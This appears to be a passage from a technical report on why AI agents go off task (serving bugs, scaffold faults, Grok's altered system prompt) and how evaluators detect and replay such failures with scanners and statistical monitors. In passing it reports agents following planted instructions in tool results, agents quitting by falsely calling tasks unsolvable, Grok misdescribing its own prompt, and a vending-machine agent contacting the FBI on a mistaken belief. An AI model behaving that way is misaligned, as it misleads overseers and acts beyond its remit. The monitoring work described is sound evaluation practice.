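In an older and much more conspicuous incident at OpenAI, The Verge reported in February 2024 that ChatGPT was switching between languages, getting stuck in loops, repeatedly correcting itself and sometimes writing gibberish. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation had introduced a bug that caused errors in low-level calculations on certain configurations of graphics chips. The model then "chose slightly wrong numbers" for its tokens, so its words made no sense.

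OpenAI identified the problem seven minutes after opening its investigation and declared ChatGPT normal again within eight hours, while Anthropic's routing error lasted a month. Much of the difference is probably due to the symptoms, since nobody could mistake the ChatGPT answers for ordinary variation. The arithmetic fault in ChatGPT alone produced several forms of off-task output, including loops.

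A similar episode in August 2026 still has no confirmed cause. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (2026) describes jumbled, meaningless text from Grok, xAI's chatbot. One user asked for a PDF and received a reply about planets and cheese. Сизов (2026), in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, reports that the fault seemed to affect Grok's own website but not its account on the social network X. Refreshing the session often helped, and TechCrunch journalists could not reproduce the fault.

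The pattern of Grok's nonsensical replies suggests a serving fault. They followed short requests, so a long or contaminated context is an unlikely cause, and the problem affected one way of accessing the chatbot but apparently not another. However, the website and the X account may use different models or settings, and xAI did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment. Grok's account called the problem a "rare temporary generation glitch", but this is weak evidence because a chatbot has no special knowledge of the servers it runs on.

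### A software fault that the model continues

In October 2025, OpenAI's Codex team spent a week investigating complaints that Codex, the company's programming agent, had become worse. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found several small causes and no single large one. One was a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the model's choice of tokens so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model was trained on, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-answer. The team estimated that this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

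Coherent text after a sudden switch in a model's output does not prove that the software was working correctly. In the published example, Codex explains a piece of code in English and then changes to Korean. The Korean sentence is still about the code and gives sensible advice on what to change if the user removes it. The software apparently pushed the text into an unusual state, and the model continued competently from there. Anthropic's token corruption, by contrast, could insert a Thai greeting that had nothing to do with the question.

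To find such causes, the Codex team linked user complaints to the hardware that produced the answers. It also tested each type of hardware and found that some older machines performed slightly worse, so it removed them. These machines would have been hard to identify from transcripts alone.

*GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) describes a developer's audit of 390,195 records from Codex, which found that the model's reasoning kept stopping at exactly 516 tokens, often before a wrong answer. If the model stopped only when it had finished reasoning, the length should vary from task to task. The fixed length suggests that software cut the reasoning off, but the count alone cannot identify which program did so or rule out a habit the model learned in training.

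### Faults in open serving software

Evaluators who run open models themselves have to watch for similar faults. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 929 bugs from five programs for running language models and traced them to 28 kinds of cause.

The most troublesome bugs for an evaluator give no error message. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved bugs of this kind in vLLM and SGLang, two popular serving programs. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was lower benchmark accuracy with answers that still looked reasonable. Others included gibberish, repetition loops and broken tool calls. The causes included faults in the programs' own logic, in the code that defines the model and in low-level calculations, as well as rounding. Because the sample came from bug reports, these shares don't show how often such faults occur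 in practice.

A bug in vLLM cut the score of Google's Gemma 3 by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations. The bug was in sliding-window attention, which restricts parts of the model to the most recent text. The effect of such a bug could easily depend on context length, and it would then look like context rot, the decline in a model's performance as its context grows.

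Gu and colleagues built a tool that compares a suspect program with a trusted but slower one, component by component. Some difference is normal because both programs round their numbers. The tool therefore calculates

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

where X_T is the suspect program's output, X_R is the trusted program's output at the same low precision, Y_R is the trusted program's output at full precision, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The bars denote the length of the difference between two vectors. If rounding moves the trusted output by 0.02 and the suspect output is also off by 0.02, R is about 1. If the suspect output is off by 0.5, R is about 25, and the component probably contains a bug or has received bad input from an earlier one. The tool looks for the earliest component where R rises and stays high. It found the right cause on the first attempt in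 80% of test cases, but it needs access to the model's internal values, so outsiders cannot use it on Claude or ChatGPT.

### Scaffolds that change the context

In a scaffold fault, the model and its servers are intact, but the software around the model gives it the wrong text. The Claude Code bug that made Claude forgetful in spring 2026 was an example. Anthropic had meant the scaffold to delete old reasoning only once, when a user returned after an hour's break, to make resuming the session cheaper. Instead, after one such break, the scaffold deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning from the current turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and it made some odd tool choices.

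The distinguishing sign is a change after an idle hour, regardless of the task or context length. Programs that called the same models directly were unaffected. Anthropic still needed more than a week to find the cause, partly because an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. According to InfoQ (2026), the company's staff were also using different builds from the public.

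Users' complaints about this bug were mixed with complaints about two other changes to Claude Code. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, and on 16 April it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words. Engineers measured the effect of the instructions by removing one line at a time and rerunning their tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance.

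InfoQ describes an outside audit in which Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Such records can show when behaviour changed, but because several changes were made to the scaffold in the same weeks, they cannot show which one was responsible.

The table lists faults in the scaffold or environment that can produce an off-task output. For each fault, it gives the pattern that would point to it and the explanation it most resembles.

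| Fault | Pattern that points to it | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation removes the task | Different models leave the task just after the scaffold cuts the context, at about the same length | Context rot |
| Bad summary | A false statement first appears in the summary, not in the messages it replaced | The model misreads a correct record |
| Repeated "continue" messages | The breakdown ends sooner if the scaffold stops or reports a specific error | Self-conditioning |
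| Text from another run | The stray text matches another transcript, down to random identifiers | Text the model invented or memorised |
| Instructions in a tool result | Only runs that read a certain file or page go off task, and they do what it told them | A useful detour |
| Altered system prompt | Unrelated conversations turn to the same subject from the same moment | A habit of a newly released model |

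Truncation is easy to overlook because the log may still contain instructions that the model no longer receives. A model that receives only some recent work, with no statement of its purpose, might reasonably continue in the wrong direction or reply with a question about what to do.

Summaries fail more gradually. In the Codex team's tests, performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and Tibo reports that the team changed the scaffold to avoid summarising earlier summaries. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would have a 77% chance of surviving five rounds and a 60% chance of surviving ten. Whether this is a scaffold fault is debatable, because the scaffold triggers each summary but the model writes it.

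"Continue" messages are more likely to prolong a breakdown than to start one, since a scaffold normally sends them only after the model has stopped calling tools. They could start one if the model has already finished its task, because it may invent more work when asked to continue.

Text from another run can enter a session through a shared folder, a shared memory file or a message sent to the wrong session. A random file name or password that existed only in the other run is much stronger evidence of this than similar wording, because two runs of the same model on the same task often produce similar sentences.

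When a model goes off task because of instructions in a tool result, both the environment and the model contribute. The page or file supplies the new task, but another model might have ignored it. If only one model follows the planted text, it switched tasks because of its own weakness.

The environment can also mislead an agent without containing any false text. Fitch, a developer, found that Codex had been silently changing environment variables, the settings that programs inherit when they start. A command could therefore behave differently for the agent than in the user's terminal. The fault shipped on 1 October 2025 and remained after the Codex team's investigation that month. Fitch reported it in January 2026. An agent that gave up on a program under these conditions might look incompetent, because the same command would work for the person checking it.

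### The Grok system-prompt episode

A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation. In May 2025, Grok's account on X began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim about attacks on white farmers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists some of these questions, which were about the renaming of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match.

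According to xAI's statement, reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), someone made an unauthorised change to the Grok account's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Newsday (2025) reports that the person was an xAI employee. xAI promised to publish its system prompts and to stop staff from changing them without review.

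xAI's account is the only source for the cause, but the pattern of replies supports it. Many unrelated conversations turned to the same political topic within hours, and CNBC could reproduce the replies. A sampling fault would be unlikely to produce the same topic each time, and contamination from earlier messages would vary between conversations. A newly trained model could have produced the same pattern, so ruling that out requires the record of what changed that night.

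An instruction had called for these replies, so strictly speaking they were not abrupt off-task outputs. They only looked that way to people who couldn't see the prompt. Grok's own explanation didn't help, because when CNBC asked whether it was programmed to promote the claim, it replied that it was not.

Two months later, another change to Grok's instructions had an effect that depended on the conversation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update to the surrounding code on 7 July led the chatbot to post Nazi references. xAI, quoted in Willison (2025), blamed in particular an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, which it said made Grok prioritise earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. Within a single thread, this would look just like context contamination. But the behaviour began across many threads after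 the same update, which pointed to a software change.

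## How can evaluators detect these outputs?

Users noticed Grok's replies about South Africa within hours because the replies were public, but a transcript from a test run may never be read by a person. An evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts, and a single one can be very long. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes one research run in which an agent and its sub-agents generated almost 13 million tokens. Evaluators therefore rely on scanners, which are automatic checks that search transcripts for a pattern using either a fixed rule or another language model.

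A scanner's recall is the share of derailed runs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of normal runs it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged runs that derailed. Precision depends on how common derailed runs are, so it can be low even when recall is high and the false-alarm rate is low.

### Counting exact repeats

The simplest detector checks for repeated text. It counts how often each sequence of n consecutive tokens occurs in the response, including overlapping ones, and flags the response if any sequence occurs at least k times. Pipis and colleagues used n = 30 and k = 20 in their study of reasoning models.

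The rule takes longer to trigger when the repeated unit is longer. If a loop repeats every L tokens, the twentieth copy of a 30-token sequence ends after 30 + 19L tokens. That is 49 tokens for a single repeated token and 505 for a 25-token sentence. A 300-token argument would have to repeat word for word for 5,730 tokens before the rule triggered.

These strict settings avoid many false alarms. When Pipis and colleagues loosened them to n = 10 and k = 10, the share of QwQ-32B's responses counted as looping at temperature 0 rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a derivation that kept reusing one algebraic expression. Small changes to the strict settings made little difference, but requiring 60 repeats instead of 20 cut the rate for the largest DeepSeek model from 37% to 22%.

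The strict rule misses loops in which the wording changes. In the problem about numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeated the same faulty argument about six times. The rule would not have flagged the response at that point because it requires 20 identical copies.

Evaluators need a separate rule for numbers, because correct calculations can contain long runs of digits. Duan and colleagues counted repeated digits as a loop when they filled more than 500 tokens, reasoning that no problem in their test needed more than 500 digits. But in one of their published examples, the task is to calculate the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and the rule would flag it if each zero is a separate token.

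For agents, comparing tool calls makes more sense. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, stopped a run if the agent made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps. This rule misses an agent that changes one character each time, and it stops an agent that repeats a call even if it is only checking whether a slow job has finished. Evaluators should also search only the model's own outputs, because a scaffold's automatic "continue" messages repeat by design.

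Evaluators can also use simple rules to flag letters from an unexpected writing system or a user's speaker label inside the model's output. The writing-system check would catch Anthropic's stray Thai greeting but miss a switch from English to Spanish, and it would raise false alarms on translation tasks.

### The Meltdown Onset Point

Khanal and colleagues looked for a way to detect broader breakdowns in 23,392 runs of ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They defined a meltdown as a change from coherent work to incoherent behaviour, such as looping over the same tool calls, contradicting earlier observations or inventing tool results. Their Meltdown Onset Point is the step at which the agent's choice of tools becomes unusually varied.

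The method takes the last five tool calls, works out the share that went to each tool and calculates the entropy of these shares, H(t), the same measure of uncertainty that researchers apply to token probabilities in loops. The detector marks the first step t at which two conditions hold:

H(t) > θ and H(t) − H(t − 5) > δ

Entropy must therefore be high and must have risen since the previous five calls. It is 0 when all five calls go to one tool and 2.32 bits (1.61 with natural logarithms) when each call goes to a different tool. Khanal and colleagues set θ at 1.711 bits and δ at 0. The table shows every way of dividing five calls among tools.

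| Calls per tool | Entropy in bits | Above the threshold? |
|---|---:|---|
| 5 | 0 | No |
| 4, 1 | 0.72 | No |
| 3, 2 | 0.97 | No |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.37 | No |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.52 | No |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.92 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.32 | Yes |

The alarm triggers only if an agent uses at least four different tools in five steps. The detector therefore misses the most common kind of loop. An agent that keeps calling one tool has an entropy of 0, and one that alternates between two tools never exceeds 0.97. Khanal and colleagues illustrate disorganised behaviour with the sequence read, write, read, search, read, write, but even this sequence stays below their threshold. The rule that stops repeated calls would also have ended many loops before they developed.

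Normal work can easily trigger it. An agent fixing a bug might spend five steps reading files, then list a directory, search the web for an error message, open a page, edit the code and run the tests. The entropy of its actions would rise from 0 to 2.32 bits. With δ at 0, any rise counts, so the second condition does little to filter out normal work like this.

The validation is weak too. Khanal and colleagues describe a procedure for labelling 50 runs by hand and choosing the thresholds that best match the labels. The thresholds they used are not among the candidates listed for that procedure and came from an automatic calibration on 1,590 runs of short tasks. They left the labelling to future work, and the table meant to report precision and recall is empty, so readers can't tell from these results how often the alarm coincides with a breakdown.

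This matters for their most striking finding, the "MOP paradox". On the longest tasks, the detector flagged 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3 and 13% by MiniMax M2.5, which were among the most successful models. It flagged no more than 4% for any other model. Llama 3.1 8B failed more than 90% of these tasks, but the detector flagged none of its runs.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that strong models melt down more because they attempt ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control. In such a spiral, they write, a model may call the same tool repeatedly with slightly different arguments, but that would lower the entropy. A simpler explanation is that stronger models use a wider range of tools and keep working longer.

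The paper's own success rates support this explanation. On medium-length tasks, the detector flagged 10% of DeepSeek V3's runs, but the model failed only about 7%, so at least a quarter of the flagged runs must have succeeded. On the longest tasks, the model failed about 20%, so the flagged runs could be almost all failures or almost all successes. Comparing the success rates of flagged and unflagged runs on the same tasks would help settle the question, as would reading the flagged transcripts, which are public. Until someone does this, the 19% figure is a measure of varied tool use, not a meltdown rate.

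Entropy might detect loops better if evaluators calculated it over complete calls, including the arguments, and looked for low values. Five identical commands would then score 0 and five different commands would score 2.32, even if all of them used the same command-line tool. Evaluators would still need to test this variant against labelled runs.

### Adding up small warning signs

CUSUM (cumulative sum) is a method for detecting a small but persistent change in a series of measurements. Duan and colleagues applied it to a model's hidden states to predict statement loops before the text began to repeat.

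They reused their simple classifier for looping and normal text. For each new sentence i, they averaged the hidden states in the last layer to get a vector h_i and calculated a score:

x_i = w·h_i + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training, and a score above 0 suggests a loop. CUSUM then keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed a reference value r:

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r)

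The total, S_i, can never fall below 0, so a long stretch of normal text can't offset a later problem. The detector raises an alarm when S_i stays above a threshold for p sentences in a row, where p was between 3 and 5 depending on the model. Duan and colleagues set the threshold at 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest total in a separate set of normal responses.

Suppose normal sentences average −2, so r = −2, and the threshold is 6. If the scores rise to −1 and stay there, the classifier still labels each sentence normal, but the total grows by 1 every time. The total passes the threshold at the seventh sentence, and with p = 5 the alarm goes off at the eleventh. A single odd sentence with a score of 2 would add only 4, which is too little to trigger the alarm.

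Across eight open models, the method predicted 64–76% of statement loops, with a false-alarm rate of 24–34%. On average, the warning came 37–51 sentences (roughly 1,300–1,900 tokens) before the loop started. Removing the requirement that the total stay high for several sentences raised recall to 72–86%, but also raised the false-alarm rate to 40–62%.

The warning time is impressive, but an evaluator who stopped runs on this signal would interrupt at least a quarter of normal responses from almost every model. The figures also come from tasks chosen to provoke loops, with roughly equal numbers of looping and normal responses. Longer runs may well produce more false alarms, because Duan and colleagues set r to the average score of normal text. Normal scores therefore don't tend to pull the total back down, and chance fluctuations will eventually carry it over any fixed threshold. A slightly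 higher r would reduce these false alarms but delay real ones.

The method needs access to the model's internal values, so developers and anyone who runs an open model can use it, but outside evaluators of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini cannot. Duan and colleagues also left out number loops.

### Measuring distance from the task

A change of subject may involve no repetition at all. One way to look for it is to convert the task description and each message into vectors with an embedding model, a program that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. If a is the vector for the task and b_i the vector for message i, the distance between them is

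d_i = 1 − (a·b_i) / (‖a‖ ‖b_i‖)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. An abrupt off-task output should appear as a sudden jump in the distance, and gradual drift as a slow rise.

This would probably catch an agent that stopped coding to describe Yellowstone. It would be much less useful for the vending-machine runs, because Claude's report to the FBI was still about the business and its $2 fee. It could also miss o3-mini's breakdown, since the model kept writing about the right task but in a format that the scaffold could not run. It can also wrongly flag useful detours. If an agent stops analysing medical data to repair a broken software package, its output becomes very different in meaning from the task, although the task may need the repair.

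Distances between messages can also reveal repetition that exact matching misses. The best evidence is Duan and colleagues' finding that meaning repeats before wording does. They grouped sentences by hidden states, but an evaluator of a closed model could try using embeddings from a separate model instead. The error rates of that method might be quite different. A careful agent that repeats the same test after each change to its code would also look repetitive.

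### Asking another model

Language models can judge things that are hard to express as a rule, such as whether a detour served the task. The evaluator gives the model a transcript, a question and a set of possible answers, and the model returns a label with an explanation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documents software that supports both these model-based scanners and simple text searches. A scanner can read all messages or only certain types, and its explanation can cite individual messages so that a person can check them.

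Whether an output is off-task depends on what came before it. "Thank you and goodbye" is a normal ending after the agent finishes a job, but in the middle of a job it means the agent is quitting. A scanner that reads only the latest output can't tell these cases apart. The scanner also needs to read the task, any later instructions and the messages just before the agent's behavior changed. It may also need the messages that follow, to see whether the agent returned to work.

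According to Meridian Labs, the function that turns messages into text for a custom scanner leaves out system messages by default. If the system message contains the task, the scanner can't compare the output with it. If it contains an instruction that caused the off-task output, as in the Grok episode, a reply that followed instructions will look like a breakdown.

Dubois and colleagues suggest that people exploring a transcript look at about five turns on either side of an interesting moment. That is often enough to decide whether an output was off-task, but not to find out why. In the vending-machine run, for example, the report to the FBI came nearly 170 messages after the mistaken belief that led to it.

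Models often overlook details in the middle of a long text, so giving the scanner the entire transcript isn't always better. Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting long transcripts into smaller parts. Splitting can hide a sudden change, though, because a part that begins just after the agent has left its task may seem consistent throughout. Overlapping the parts and repeating the task description in each one would reduce this risk.

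Scanners can also go off task. Dubois and colleagues found that their scanner sometimes continued the cybersecurity challenge instead of grading the transcript, so they made the instructions more explicit. Scanners also sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. Requiring them to cite the relevant messages makes this easier to notice.

Pilditch and colleagues' software, also called Transect, places model-generated labels on the same timeline as recorded events such as compactions, so a reader can see whether a change in behaviour came after the context was shortened. Runs with several agents need extra care because the software's built-in scanner labels each sub-agent by the instructions it received, not the work it did. A sub-agent told to run an experiment would be labelled as running one even if it wrote poetry. In the run that the researchers examined, sub-agents generated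 89% of the tokens.

### How accurate are model scanners?

The best published result is for refusals. Dubois and colleagues first searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" in transcripts of cybersecurity challenges. This found a few refusals but missed many that used other words. They then asked a language model to classify whole transcripts and compared its answers with human labels for 400 of them. Its F1 score was 0.998 for whether the agent had refused. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

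F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect score is 1. The scanner also assigned the correct label in 99% of cases, using four labels that ranged from no refusal to persistent refusal.

That result may not carry over to other off-task outputs. Dubois and colleagues considered refusals relatively objective, and the researcher who developed the scanner also supplied the labels. While reviewing the results, the team noticed agents that abandoned the task by claiming it was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal and retested the scanner on the same labelled set, which was an easier test than a fresh set of transcripts would have been.

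Results were much less consistent in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026). Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues built scanners for four faults in tests: broken tools, leaked answers, unclear answer formats and tasks that an agent could pass by guessing. They tested the scanners, using GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on transcripts from benchmarks that included some not used in development. In five widely used benchmarks, the scanners found real faults, including some that human reviewers would have struggled to find alone. They also missed some faults, and their accuracy varied substantially between benchmarks, types of fault and scanner models.

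These faults are not off-task outputs, although a broken tool can cause one. The study is still a reason not to assume that a scanner will work as well on a new test as on the one its developers used. It may also overstate the scanners' performance, because the people who labelled the 742 final transcripts could see the scanners' answers and may have been influenced by them.

Mohl and colleagues also found too few clear faults in natural transcripts, so they created artificial ones by altering tasks and prompts, and used these only during development. An evaluator could similarly insert digressions into normal transcripts. Recall on these would probably overstate recall on natural digressions, since an inserted paragraph about Yellowstone is easier to spot than an agent's gradual drift toward calling the FBI.

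Evaluators can combine several scanners by majority vote, but this helps less when the scanners make the same mistakes. If three scanners each missed 10% of derailed runs independently, a majority vote would miss only 2.8%. If they all missed the same runs, for example because none had received the system message, the vote would still miss 10%. Pilditch and colleagues stress that agreement between models, or between repeated answers from one model, does not show that a label is correct. To establish that, evaluators need to compare the scanners' labels with labels that people have checked.

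### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 runs and 2% of them, or 20, have derailed. A scanner with 90% recall flags 18 of these. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also flags 49 of the 980 normal runs. Only 18 of the 67 flagged runs have derailed, so the scanner's precision is 27%.

In general, if a share π of runs has derailed, the recall is R and the false-alarm rate is f, precision is

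P = πR / [πR + (1 − π)f]

To reach a precision of 90% in this example, the scanner would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2%.

The mix of runs in a validation set can therefore make a scanner look much better than it will be in practice. With equal numbers of derailed and normal runs, this scanner would have a precision of 95% and an F1 score of 0.92. In the 1,000 runs above, its F1 score is 0.41, although its recall and false-alarm rate are the same.

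Duan and colleagues' loop detector would do even worse. For Qwen3-8B, it caught 64% of statement loops and wrongly flagged 30% of normal responses. If 3% of responses contained a statement loop, it would flag about 19 real loops and 291 normal responses in every thousand, so only 6% of its alarms would be correct.

When a scanner judges each message separately, every message also adds another chance of a false alarm, just as every request adds a small chance of reaching a faulty server. Long runs would then seem to go off task more often than they do.

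Because of false alarms, the share of flagged runs is a poor estimate of how many derailed. In the example it is 6.7%, more than three times the true figure. An evaluator who knows the scanner's error rates can correct for this:

estimated share = (flagged share − f) / (R − f)

In this example, the correction gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which matches the true rate. But when derailed runs are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the false-alarm rate were 6% and the evaluator assumed 5%, the estimate would be 3.2% instead of 2%.

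### Combining rules, models and people

Evaluators should run simple rule-based checks on every transcript to find long exact repeats, identical tool calls, repeated replies without a valid tool call, unexpected scripts and invented speaker labels. These checks take very little compute and give the same result each time, but they will miss most changes of subject and many resignations. Evaluators should therefore also use a model scanner on every transcript, including those the rules did not flag. A separate check of the environment can show whether a tool failed just before the change.

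How to combine the results depends on what happens to a flagged run. Suppose two detectors each have 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, with independent errors. Flagging a run when either detector gives a positive result would catch 19.8 of the 20 derailed runs on average, along with about 96 normal ones. Requiring a positive result from both would reduce the false alarms to 2 or 3 but catch 16.2 derailed runs. Real detectors tend to miss some of the same derailed runs, so accepting a positive result from either would usually improve recall by less than this.

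Since a person should read the flagged runs anyway, it is better to flag a run when either detector raises an alarm. In this example, that means checking about 115 excerpts instead of reading 1,000 transcripts. If an alarm stops the run automatically, a false alarm destroys a valid measurement, so it makes more sense to require alarms from both detectors or to limit automatic stops to very strict rules for exact repetition.

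The human reader should see the task, the messages around the flagged output and, if the cause of the change isn't clear, the earlier part of the run. Dubois and colleagues advise hiding the scanner's answer from human labellers when measuring its accuracy. Evaluators should look especially closely at cases where the rules and the model disagree, because these often reveal an unclear definition or a type of output that one method can't detect.

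People also need to read some unflagged runs to find what the scanners missed, and a small sample is not enough. In the single-scanner example, 2 of the 933 unflagged runs are derailed, so a random sample of 100 would have only a 20% chance of including at least one of them.

Mohl and colleagues calculated how many runs evaluators must check to rule out a given rate of problems. If a share v of runs has the problem and a reviewer recognises it with probability s, the chance of finding none in n independent runs is

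(1 − vs)^n

If people recognise 80% of problems and scanners recognise 50%, an evaluator who finds no problems needs about 75 runs read by people, or 120 checked by a scanner, to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of runs are affected. For a limit of 2%, the numbers rise to roughly 190 and 300. An evaluation with only five or ten long runs per model can't provide this assurance, however carefully people read them, but it is small enough for someone to check every run.

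## What should be logged, and how can the cause be tested?

A scanner can find the message where a run went off task, but it can't establish why. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone labeling a finished transcript cannot separate what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. Shah (2026) reports in *Causal Agent Replay* that the best language model on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed agent runs, identified the decisive step only about 14% of the time. To test a suspected cause, an evaluator has to change it and run the model again, which requires a log detailed enough to recreate the run as it was just before it went wrong.

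### What the record should hold

| Item to log | What it can help rule out |
|---|---|
| Exact input tokens for every call | The scaffold dropped the task, mislabelled a speaker or mixed in text from another run |
| Exact output tokens | The model answered normally and other software garbled the text |
| Probabilities of the chosen token and its main rivals | An unlucky draw |
| Temperature, top-p threshold, penalties and random seed | Someone changed the settings between runs |
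| Versions of the model, scaffold and serving software, and the server used | A fault confined to one server or release |
| Truncation and compaction events, with the text before and after | The model lost its instructions or received a false summary |
| Complete tool results, including errors | A broken tool or planted instructions diverted the agent |
| Timestamps | The trouble began with an update or after an idle period |
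| Snapshots of files and running programs | The environment changed in a way that the messages don't show |
| The first off-task message and the messages around it | The output was a useful detour or a reply to a new instruction |

Outside evaluators usually can't see which server handled a request, and many providers don't reveal token probabilities. Evaluators can still save the request identifiers so that the provider's engineers can look up the server later.

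Logging tokens as well as text matters because the markers that separate speakers are special tokens. When Claude Code wrote itself messages beginning "Human:", a token log would have shown whether the model had produced a real speaker marker or just the word as ordinary text.

Token probabilities can help narrow down the cause further. If the first off-task token had a probability of 0.3, the model had made the change fairly likely, so the cause must be whatever produced that probability. If the probability was 0.00001, either the draw was extremely unlucky or the sampling software made an error. A top-p threshold of 0.9 should almost always exclude such an unlikely token, so its appearance under that setting would suggest a bug.

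Small numerical differences between runs are less likely to explain an extreme change. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same questions on four open models while varying the other questions in the batch. The resulting noise noticeably shifted probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but affected those near 0 or 1 much less. Rounding could easily change which of two plausible tokens is chosen, but it is unlikely to make a nearly impossible token nearly certain.

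Logged probabilities can be wrong. During Anthropic's token corruption fault, for example, a log would have made the stray tokens look as if they came from the model. With an open model, an evaluator can check the logged probabilities by running the recorded tokens through a trusted server and comparing the results.

### The seven-step procedure

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a general procedure for analysing logs, written by Dubois and colleagues from several organisations, including METR, which evaluates AI models, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The procedure has seven steps, which apply to off-task outputs as follows.

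1. **Define the purpose.** Evaluators might want to know whether off-task outputs distorted a score, or what caused them. The second aim needs much more detailed records.
2. **Prepare a database of logs.** They should be able to sort the runs by model, task, server, date and scaffold version.
3. **Explore the logs.** They read some transcripts in full and look especially at runs that hit a token limit, produced tool errors or had very different results on repeated attempts.
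4. **Refine the question.** "Why did the agent fail?" could become "Do changes of subject usually begin within five messages of a compaction?"
5. **Develop a scanner.** It should return the position of the first off-task message, because replay tests start just before it. A second scanner can check the environment. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists a ready-made one that finds attempts to call unavailable tools.
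6. **Validate the scanner.** Evaluators compare its answers with human labels, including for runs it did not flag.
7. **Use the results.** They can compare off-task rates across servers, versions and context lengths, and choose runs to replay.

The second step can easily discard the evidence. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs from the database before looking for refusals, though they note that whether to exclude such logs depends on the purpose of the analysis. A derailed run is especially likely to be incomplete, because a loop can exhaust the token limit and an incoherent tool call can crash the scaffold.

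Suppose 10 of 100 runs derail, and 8 of those 10 end early, as do 5 of the other 90. Deleting the incomplete runs leaves 2 derailed runs out of 87, so the apparent derailment rate falls from 10% to 2.3%.

A similar problem arose in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which disturbed models' internal activity and asked the models to report on it. Stronger disturbances led to more answers that the software couldn't read, so dropping those answers removed more disturbed trials than undisturbed ones and biased the comparison. Evaluators of long runs can avoid this by keeping every run in the database, recording why each one ended, and reporting results with and without the incomplete runs.

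Even a complete database shows only associations. Off-task outputs might cluster after compactions because the summaries are bad, or because difficult tasks produce long runs that need more compactions.

### Rebuilding the moment before the change

A replay starts from a prefix, which is everything up to a chosen message. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which uses replay to improve how agents manage their context, keeps the prefix fixed and edits only what the model sees at one decision. Rerunning the whole task takes more compute, and the results are harder to interpret because later events can differ for reasons unrelated to the edit.

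For an agent, the evaluator has to restore the environment as well as the text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how reliable this is by saving 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program, rather than a language model, then continued from the restored copies. The copies always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

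The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved and restored it, every copy matched the original. To validate a replay, evaluators should therefore compare the copies with the original run as well as with each other. Checking only the final scores would have missed the problem, because the scores never differed.

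Replaying the model exactly is often impossible too, because commercial services' outputs vary even at temperature 0, and Shah notes that some frontier models don't accept a temperature setting. Evaluators who run open models themselves have more control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that gives repeatable results with a fixed seed, even at higher temperatures, but slows the software by about 34% on average. Without such a mode, evaluators have to run many replays and compare how often the model goes off task.

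### Replaying the same prefix

The simplest test is to run the unchanged prefix many times. If the model goes off task in 1 of 50 replays, the original output was probably a rare random result. If it does so in 48 of 50, the change was almost inevitable by that point, whether because of the context, the model or the server. Even if it never does so in 50 replays, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

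Repeating this from several earlier messages can show when a breakdown became hard to avoid. Suppose, for illustration, that the vending-machine agent broke down in 20% of replays from just before the failed restocking and in 95% of replays from just after its first email about a system failure. An evaluator would concentrate on the few messages in between.

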